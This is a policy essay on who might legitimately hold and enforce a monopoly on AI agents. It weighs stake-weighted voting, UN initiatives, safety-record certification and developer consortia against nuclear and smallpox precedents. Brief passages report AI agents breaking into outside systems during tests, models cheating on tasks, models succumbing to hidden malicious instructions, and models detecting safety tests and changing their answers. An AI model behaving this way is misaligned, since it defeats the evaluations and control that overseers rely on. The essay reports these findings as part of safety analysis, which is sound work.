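*sᵢ* = |*uᵢ*(ban) − *uᵢ*(no ban)|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote counts in proportion to *sᵢ*, the ban wins exactly when the total of *uᵢ*(ban) over all voters exceeds the total of *uᵢ*(no ban). The weighted vote therefore picks the option that does more good overall, which an equal vote may not do. For example, if a ban would lower wellbeing by 9 units in one country and raise it by 2 units in each of two others of the same size, it would pass two to one with equal votes, despite doing more harm than good, but fail nine to four with weighted votes.

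People's stakes in controlling AI agents depend on the kind of danger. If a single uncontrolled agent could kill everyone, each person has nearly the same overwhelming stake in preventing it, and weighting votes by stake gives nearly the same result as one person, one vote. If the danger is more like a wave of cyberattacks, the stakes vary, and poor countries may have larger ones because they are less able to defend themselves. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six.

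Under stake weighting, the more the arrangement favored the tier's likely members, the more votes they would have, because they have a great deal to gain from a monopoly on agents and a large gain counts as a large stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not tie their principle to one account of people's interests, so a defender could count only basic interests, such as safety and livelihood, and leave out the profits from exclusivity. But someone would then have to decide which interests are basic, and every government would have reason to overstate its own.

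A more workable version would vary countries' voting power by question. All countries might have an equal say on when enforcers may use force, while those with large data centres might have more say over the details of inspection, since they would bear most of its cost. Negotiators could do this with rough judgments about stakes, without calculating a number for each person's stake.

### What governments and the UN asked for in 2026

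Supporters of wider representation in AI governance often begin with the count of excluded countries in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN advisory body for which Chesterman worked. Members of the body wrote in the South China Morning Post that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were left out of every initiative they examined. They also found that only the G7 countries had joined all the initiatives, but no other country could have done so, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. The 118 countries were still excluded, though mostly from non-binding agreements.

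The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly has since created both. The advisory body also said that governments might need an international agency with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend one.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has repeatedly argued for representation. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that every nation "needs a seat at the table", as UN News (2026) reported. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he came close to stating the all-affected principle. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. He also said the UN should lead because it is the only body that represents the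 whole world.

Guterres supported that claim by saying that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He presumably meant talks devoted to governing AI, since every UN member could join the debates when the General Assembly adopted its first AI resolutions in 2024. There is better evidence that poorer countries take part in technical work when they have the chance. Biometric Update reports that in June, 29 of the 42 national delegations at a meeting of the UN telecoms agency's security standards group came from countries that borrow from the World Bank.

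Guterres asked only that governments develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. In September Guterres also said that the countries with the most advanced AI should contact each other and agree on common guardrails, as Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports. So even Guterres, the most prominent advocate of a seat for everyone, seems to expect the leading AI states to act first.

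On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

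Twenty-two leaders signed the call at its launch: the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues. The signatories did not say which states would run the institution or how those states would vote. The original signatories were not very representative. Their 20 countries have about 490 million people, or 6 per cent of humanity. They included two African states, Kenya and South Africa, and no Latin American ones. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

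China has gathered a different set of countries. On 16 July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. None of the six named countries originally signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

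The organisation began with more African members than the call did, but most UN members had no part in founding it either. A member with a full vote may still have little influence if another member supplies most of the money, staff and chips. If both groups grew, each could claim to speak for much of the world, and a tier that based its authority on representation would have to explain why its group was the representative one.

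Singapore has proposed a single UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which would avoid that rivalry if enough governments joined. Biometric Update reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration of support organised by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action. The signatories argue that countries without major AI companies are already building AI into public services and infrastructure but have no say over how developers make or release it. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue for May 2027.

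### If the majority wanted agents

These proposals mostly concern testing, standards and access. None of them would create a tier that holds agents and denies them to others, and some of the same people want wider access to powerful AI. In his Shanghai speech, published by UN India, Guterres called for open models that countries can adapt, and praised China's open-source strategy. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in Bridgetown that all countries should be able to develop and use AI as suits them, according to Xinhua. Participants at the summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to make this possible. But nobody can recall an open model once its developer has released the weights, and a skilled team could turn a capable one into an agent.

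A fully representative body might therefore reject the denial or adopt a weak one. Anyone who thinks a single rogue agent could kill everybody will see this as a fatal flaw, because the majority would be risking the minority's lives as well as its own. The all-affected principle does not prevent this, since it gives the minority a say but not a veto.

Defenders can answer that poorer countries ask for open models partly because they do not expect a better offer. If the tier's members guaranteed them good AI services, many governments might give up agents they had little prospect of building. Defenders can also ask what right a few states would have to impose a ban that most of humanity had considered and rejected. Most people would probably accept the ban if the danger were certain and total, but it is uncertain and disputed. The less sure the enforcers can be, the stronger the case for putting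 the question to everyone.

### Whom a world body would represent

In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would correct this, but it would give the Indian and Chinese governments together about a third of the votes. Regional seats, like those that elected members hold on the Security Council, would keep a council small. But a state that wins such a seat need not speak for its neighbours, and Pakistan, for example, would not regard India as its representative.

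Any scheme based on states also gives people's votes to governments that they may not have chosen. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. A government that jails its critics might use its seat to protect its own surveillance systems. The founders could admit only democracies, but most people would then have no representative, and those left out already have little say at home. Even an unelected government may share some interests with its population, such as avoiding foreign strikes on its territory. And an elected American government answers to Americans and has no mandate from Kenyans.

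Somebody also has to draw up the list of people affected, which raises Goodin's first problem again, because whoever does it needs authority before any vote has conferred it. A worldwide ban makes the task easier because it affects every country. But the UN's list of 193 members leaves out the 23 million people of Taiwan, and any list of living voters leaves out people not yet born, who could lose as much as anyone. Once enforcers made narrower decisions, such as cutting off one country's supply of chips, people would again dispute who was affected. In practice the founders, including the most capable states, would probably settle the list.

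Citizens' assemblies can represent people without going through governments. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them evidence and time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, wants global citizens' assemblies on AI and a parliamentary assembly at the UN, Biometric Update reports. The Global Assembly of 2021 is a precedent. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 people from around the world, who met online before the Glasgow climate summit and agreed on a declaration.

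An assembly of 100 can reflect humanity's broad make-up, with 17 or 18 members each from India and China, but it would rarely include anyone from a particular small country. Barbados has about 280,000 people, so about one in 300 such assemblies would include a Barbadian. Chance can also skew the assembly's views. If half of humanity favoured a ban, the share of supporters drawn would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. A thousand members would narrow the range to about 47 to 53 per cent, but would make discussion harder.

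The governments at Glasgow were free to ignore the declaration. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion. The government put the constitutional ban to a referendum the next year, and 66 per cent voted to remove it. The Irish assembly had influence because a parliament and an electorate could act on its advice, and no world institution could do the same for a global assembly. A global assembly might still be useful on questions that need no secret intelligence, such as how much risk people will accept or which services the tier should share. It would also be one answer to the question Altman and his co-authors left open in 2023, of how the public could set the outer bounds for AI.

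### A say over the rules without a share of the agents

A body that represented everyone would be large and probably slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Finnish and Norwegian call, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undeterred. He would rather the European Union and the United States enforced their existing laws. Delay would be a bigger problem in an emergency, when an agent might spread through several countries before the full body had agreed on its agenda.

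Large bodies also leak. The IAEA sends its confidential reports on Iran to its board of governors, and journalists have often obtained them within hours. Theft of the technology would be worse. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which built its enrichment programme on them. Stolen model weights could be more dangerous, because a thief with enough chips could run them immediately.

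The two objections apply most strongly to a representative body that holds agents itself, which the all-affected principle does not require. Goodin's argument is about having a say in decisions, and citizens can have a say over the police without carrying guns. Under this version of the criterion, a small group of enforcers would hold whatever agents the work required. A body representing all countries would write the rules on what counts as an agent, when enforcers may use force, which services they must share, and when an enforcer loses its place.

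The World Health Organization works somewhat like this. Its member states jointly adopt the rules on international health emergencies, and its director-general declares an emergency on the advice of a small committee. This is faster than a vote of all the members, though not always fast enough. On 23 January 2020 the committee could not agree on whether Covid-19 was an emergency, and the declaration came a week later. For AI, the representative body could authorise certain urgent actions in advance and review them afterwards.

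Secrecy is harder, because a governing body has to check the enforcers without learning how to copy their agents. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, in the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. The two governments never used the system, but the engineers showed that such a check was feasible. A check on an AI agent would probably be harder to design, because the agent's behavior varies from task to task.

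Even a well-informed governing body would need some leverage over enforcers stronger than itself. Countries without advanced AI can offer customers. Mottley argued in Bridgetown that a buyer's ability to cut off an AI model should be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reports. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a message to the summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the safety principles of his Paris Call. Barbados could not enforce such terms alone, but the European Union could, and a large group of poorer countries might manage it together. This leverage would last only while the tier's members needed foreign customers. Their agents could make them rich enough to do without, so the other countries would need to secure their say before the tier had its agents.

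## The case for choosing by safety record: certified states and developer consortia

Even if every country helped write the rules, someone would still have to hold the agents. People prefer most dangerous things to be held by someone who has handled them carefully before. The safety-record criterion applies this preference to AI, and would give places in the tier to careful governments or companies regardless of their wealth or population.

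### Why careful people might have a right to rule

The best argument for this criterion comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), although Raz was writing about the authority of governments and laws. He thought that authority exists to serve the people under it. His normal justification thesis holds that a body normally has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement.

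Raz added that people should act on such instructions instead of weighing the reasons themselves, and not treat them as one more thing to weigh. A simple case shows why. Suppose a ministry correctly judges whether an AI system is safe seven times out of ten, and the enforcers do so nine times out of ten. If the ministry obeys only when it agrees, it is still acting on its own judgement and will be right seven times out of ten. To do better, it has to obey even when it thinks the enforcers are wrong.

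Every government already has reason to keep dangerous agents off its territory. If some body is much better at recognising them, governments that follow it will suffer fewer disasters, and on Raz's account this gives the body authority over those governments on that subject. A record of careful work is the obvious evidence of who judges well. A body could qualify this way without a vote or a large army, which may appeal to people who distrust great powers and doubt that 193 governments can act together quickly.

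Raz accepted that authority varies from person to person. A government may have authority over most people about the safety of medicines but none over an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, careful enforcers might have authority over a country with no AI specialists but none over Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests advanced models itself. Defenders can reply that Britain also benefits from a single rule that everyone follows. But any body that governments were willing to obey could provide one, so the most careful body would have no special claim.

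Carefulness also does not guarantee impartiality. If the enforcers in the example decided half their cases for their own commercial benefit and were right in only half of those, they would be right seven times out of ten overall, and the ministry would gain nothing by obeying them.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that being worth following is different from having a right to command. A woman might save far more for retirement by doing whatever a financial expert told her, but the expert would have no right to give her orders. This objection matters for a body that could shut down a country's data centres. The best reply is that a badly managed agent would also endanger people in other countries, who can reasonably demand that its government take care. But everyone in danger can make that demand, so it does not explain why the most careful should enforce it.

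In a later essay, "The Problem of Authority" (2006), Raz argued that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Enforcers with an excellent but secret safety record would fail this test. Choosing members by safety record therefore depends on whether outsiders can check how careful they have been.

### Earning a place by regulating at home

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes a club that states could join by accepting rules for their own AI industries. Members would hold the most advanced AI systems on their territory to common standards limited to preventing global catastrophes. They would share the benefits of AI, especially with members in the Global South, and keep high-risk systems and the chips for building them away from states outside the club.

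O'Keefe would build the club around the United States and its democratic allies, because they dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, but he would admit most states willing to accept all its conditions. He doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, so an international organisation would issue standards and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would end its access to the club's chips and software.

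*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a similar scheme in more detail. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking that each had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. One possible standard would require a licence for any model that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, the same figure as the upper threshold in the MIRI draft. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so a state with leading laboratories would not have to show the laboratories' secrets to foreign inspectors.

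Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They could refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to adopt these bans to be certified. Every member's law would then already impose the punishment, and states would have to act together to stop it. Under most agreements, members have to decide to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to the others. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could still collapse if a few large markets left.

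Aviation already works somewhat like this. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, checks whether foreign regulators meet international standards and restricts airlines from countries whose regulators do not. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The restrictions applied even to airlines that might have been safe, which gave those airlines a reason to press their own government for better regulation.

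Choosing members by safety record also creates better incentives than choosing them by capability. A government that wants a seat has to pass laws and train inspectors, which benefits its citizens even if it never gets one. Governments would still compete for seats, but the competition would be much less dangerous than a race to build agents.

However, a certificate would cover only part of a country's AI. Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence systems because they expect the serious risks to appear first in private industry and think arms control would take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, and that the rules for those areas are often unpublished. In an enforcer tier, the agents that outsiders feared most would probably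 belong to the military or intelligence services. O'Keefe sees the same problem. He thinks his plan works best if private companies do most of the development, and he worries that states would go easy on their national champions or build powerful systems themselves.

The founders might also certify countries because they are allies. The American chip export rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the most favoured as a small set of close allies who faced almost no restrictions. Other countries could not have joined that group just by training better inspectors. O'Keefe leaves open whether his club should admit only democracies, but he thinks it would be seriously weakened without China if Chinese efforts to build an independent chip industry succeed. In that case, the club would have reason to admit China because of its chips, whatever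 its safety record.

### The companies as enforcers

A developer consortium would assign enforcement to the people who know the systems best. Companies see their own models fail before anyone else does, and they employ many of the engineers a government would need in order to explain the failures. They can also withdraw a model in minutes.

The nearest thing to such a consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It shares information and develops safety practices, and has no power to deny agents to anyone. But its entry criteria resemble those a consortium of enforcers might use. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, and publish guidelines for managing them. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or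 suspend a release, support outside research and evaluation, and commit to at least three years of funding.

These criteria mostly concern procedures, so a company can meet them without showing that its reviews have ever stopped anything. The members also control the body that applies the criteria. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, the board is made up of representatives of the member companies, whose fees fund the organisation. At the forum's launch, its founders promised an advisory board to help guide its priorities, but as of September 2026 the page's account of governance mentions only the members' board and an executive director.

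In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Under the scale, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much dangerous capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range it covers, and how easy it is to find and use. The forum invited public comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors reach the same ratings. A common scale is useful, but the companies writing this one also make the safeguards whose failures it rates.

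The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed it with President Trump, as did OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company also brings in an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee oversees everything and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

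Outside auditing is a real improvement on internal review, but the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not provide for a public body to choose the auditors, read their reports or penalise a company that ignores them. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

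The government took a small step beyond self-policing in October. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group, commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one of its members to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). OpenAI also announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). These evaluators could reveal much more than an annual auditor if they could publish what they found.

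Companies that enforced a ban on others would also face a legal problem. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to shut out a rival. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers who boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs and ran private tribunals to fine their own members. The judges objected that the guild had become "an extra-governmental agency". An AI consortium that cut off a start-up's cloud computing because the start-up was building agents would look much like the guild.

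A consortium of AI developers could not easily use safety as a defense under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Congress could exempt an AI consortium from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act has let the government shield some agreements between companies, including one on medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But a consortium that relied on an exemption would owe its power to the government that granted it, and other countries would have no reason to see it as neutral.

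### What happened to Anthropic in June 2026

Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model led Trump to sign an order on 2 June 2026 setting up voluntary government checks on models up to 30 days before release, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. Ten days later, the government imposed a restriction on foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone.

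According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), officials were worried about the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the government placed export controls on the models and worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before letting them back on the market. Soon afterwards, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

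These events show that a state can override a leading AI company within days, using powers it already has. That is reassuring for anyone who fears an unaccountable consortium, but much less so for people outside the United States. The government restricted access by nationality, and a careful hospital in Kenya lost access along with everyone else. A consortium of American companies would in practice be subject to the American government, and excluded states would treat its decisions as Washington's.

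It is also hard to tell whether the government was right, because its framework for evaluating models was secret. Fortune quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". By Raz's later argument, it is very difficult to know that a government deserves obedience if it hides its standards, even if those standards are good.

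Governments do not always reward caution, either. The Pentagon had recently banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. If a state can punish a company for refusing to allow certain uses of its systems, the company's safety record depends partly on how well it can resist its own government.

### Can anyone measure safety?

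The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to grade AI companies. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and organised a public call in 2023 to pause AI development. The summer 2026 edition, the latest as of the beginning of December, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts, including Trager, chose their own weights for the indicators and graded each company in six areas. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

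The scores run on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth nothing.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
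| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Anthropic ranked highest in the month after the government overruled it. No company got above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the danger of losing control of AI altogether and matters most for an enforcer tier. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

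Using these grades to choose members would be difficult. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If one of the seven experts had marked it one step higher overall, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to pass. Such a small difference hardly matters in a published ranking, but it would decide who could hold agents under a rule that admitted only companies with a C+ or better. The companies that signed the White House accord range from Anthropic's C+ to xAI's F.

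The index also rewards transparency, since 10 of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and the index cannot fully separate a careless company from a secretive one. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models. The complaint is self-interested but has some force, because people disagree about whether open models are reckless or useful.

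Grades for companies also conflict with grades for their governments. The European Union has one of the strictest AI laws in the world, but its leading AI company came last. The United States relied mainly on voluntary federal arrangements and had the top four companies. The organisation Trager and colleagues propose might certify France and refuse the United States, while a consortium based on the index would admit the American companies and exclude the French one. One argument for certifying countries is that laws last longer than company policies, which even good companies can change overnight, as the weakened pause promises suggest. But a law does little if the regulator cannot tell when a company breaks it.

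In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades, both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. These were some of the year's most worrying failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions an incident at Meta. The incidents at Anthropic went back to April, well before the panel's deadline, but the company did not disclose them until the end of July, so the experts had no way of knowing that the record they were grading was already out of date.

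Incident records do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are more dangerous than Mistral. They run some of the most capable agents, give them more chances to go wrong, look harder for trouble, and have told the public what they found. If founders counted incidents against applicants, they would favour companies that tested little and disclosed less. Aviation partly solves this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA have usually escaped a penalty for it. An AI tier could do the same, although it would then have to admit members whose failures it knew about.

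Direct tests of the models avoid some of these problems, but different tests produce different rankings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the security company Gray Swan launched in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to cheat on a task to get a good score, at 0.8 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time. But two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which succeeded against them only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. Google's safety record would therefore depend on which models and tests were chosen. Models may also behave better during tests than in ordinary use. According to a report on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI finds that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests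 and adapt their answers.

Even an honest and complete record would say little about rare disasters. Suppose a company has run advanced agents for *n* years without a catastrophe. The highest yearly chance of catastrophe, *p*, that still fits this record at the usual 95 per cent standard is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After five years without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper bound on a company's yearly chance of causing one is still about 45 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 per cent would take about 300 such years. Founders would therefore have to judge companies by their smaller failures and the quality of their procedures. These probably predict catastrophes to some extent, but nobody knows how well.

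### India's nuclear record

Governments have sometimes rewarded a country for its record even though its legal status counted against it. India had long objected to the nuclear treaty's cut-off date. After India's 1974 nuclear test, several governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear exports. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to seek an exception for India. Their joint statement described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology".

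India argued that it had built nuclear weapons but had not helped others build them. It promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspection, keep its export controls in line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, and continue its voluntary halt on nuclear testing. On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to allow nuclear trade with India. The day before, India's foreign minister had repeated the promise on testing to reassure the most reluctant members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand.

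The record helps explain why India won an exemption and Pakistan did not. Pakistan had the same legal status and wanted the same treatment, but Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The exemption also gave India a reason to keep its promises.

But India's safety record persuaded governments that already had other reasons to agree. American officials wanted India as a counterweight to China, and French, Russian and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. The record was also flawed, since the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Israel proposed general criteria in 2007 by which any state outside the treaty could qualify for nuclear trade, but the suppliers made an exception for India alone.

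The exemption let India take part in nuclear trade but gave it no say in the rules. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China objected that members must first sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For an AI tier, the nearest equivalent would be a state that earned chips and services through good conduct but was never admitted as a member.

### The last two smallpox laboratories

The handling of smallpox comes closer to an enforcer tier, because two laboratories keep a virus that everyone else has agreed to give up. In the mid-1970s, more than seventy laboratories reported having it. In 1978, as the World Health Organization (WHO) was completing its eradication campaign, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. Investigators concluded that the source was a laboratory below her workplace that studied the virus. WHO pressed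 laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by 1984 only one American and one Soviet laboratory officially still had the virus.

The American stock of smallpox virus is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The Russian one moved from Moscow to the Vector centre in Siberia in 1994. WHO teams inspect safety at both sites about every two years, and a WHO committee reviews research proposals. The World Health Assembly, where every member state has a vote, decides whether to keep the stocks. It has set dates for destroying them and then postponed the decision, partly because the two governments wanted to continue research.

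Much of this arrangement has worked. Cutting the number of laboratories from seventy to two removed most of the places where an accident could happen, and smallpox has not returned. The states without the virus gave up little, because almost nobody had a use for it, whereas states denied AI agents might be giving up a great deal.

The laboratories were chosen only partly for their care and expertise. Both had worked with WHO on smallpox, but they also belonged to the two superpowers, neither of which would have trusted the other with the only stock. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union, one of the two custodians, had secretly produced smallpox by the ton as a weapon. Inspecting the freezers and air filters at an official repository would not have revealed this. AI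 inspectors could similarly miss a member's undeclared agents if they examined only the declared ones.

The denial was also incomplete. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that officials had not known about. The vials had done no harm in storage. A forgotten copy of an agent's weights would also be harmless until somebody ran it, but it would be much easier to copy.

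### Who certifies the certifiers?

Choosing members by safety record requires someone to decide whose record is good enough. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) identifies two common ways certification fails: an organisation may earn the certificate without changing what it does, or follow the rules without achieving what the certificate was for. The paper recommends relying on criteria that stay useful over time, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical ones as AI changes. This is sensible for ordinary products, but an enforcer tier would need the technical criteria to catch a dangerous agent, and those would go out of date fastest.

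The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a trusted certifier can fail. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the work, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and dozens of other countries did the same before the FAA acted two days later. In 2021, the same agency downgraded Mexico's regulator. The other countries could reject the FAA's judgment on the 737 MAX because they had their own regulators. If only the tier's members were allowed to understand advanced agents, nobody outside the tier could do the same.

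National systems solve the problem by making inspectors answer to a higher authority. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board, the president nominates the commissioners, and voters choose the president. The White House accord has no such board, although Congress could create one. Internationally, there is no electorate for such a board to answer to.

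Trager and colleagues suggest a board that mixes states with advanced AI, states without it, technical experts and civil society. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. Chambers help only if members cannot pack them with supporters. In 1980 American steel producers paid for about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and attend its annual meeting, where they defeated a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later refused to protect the producers from an antitrust claim.

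States can also certify one another, as O'Keefe suggests. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has its members assess each other's laws and how well they work. Members do not always protect their friends. The task force put two of its own members on its list of countries under increased monitoring, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But the United States stayed off the list after assessors gave its rules on disclosing who owns companies their lowest mark in 2016. An AI tier would have even more trouble disciplining its strongest member, because that member would have the most powerful agents.

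The first certifiers would be the hardest to appoint, since no earlier certifiers could vouch for them. Founders could choose them by lot from qualified people, or let each side strike out the other's nominees, as parties to an arbitration often do. Either method would prevent the tier from picking its own judges, but a state that had never agreed to the procedure could still reject the result.

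## The case for choosing by consent of the states to be bound

Choosing enforcers by consent would give states less ground for rejecting them, because the states under the ban would have authorised every member of the tier. Even the most capable and careful candidate would have no right to a seat without those states' consent.

International lawyers have long held a general version of this view. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding states come from their own free will, expressed in treaties or in customs they accept as law. No government stands above the others, so an international body has only the authority that states have given it. For example, the IAEA may inspect a Japanese reactor because Japan signed an agreement allowing inspections.

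### What agreement adds to good judgement

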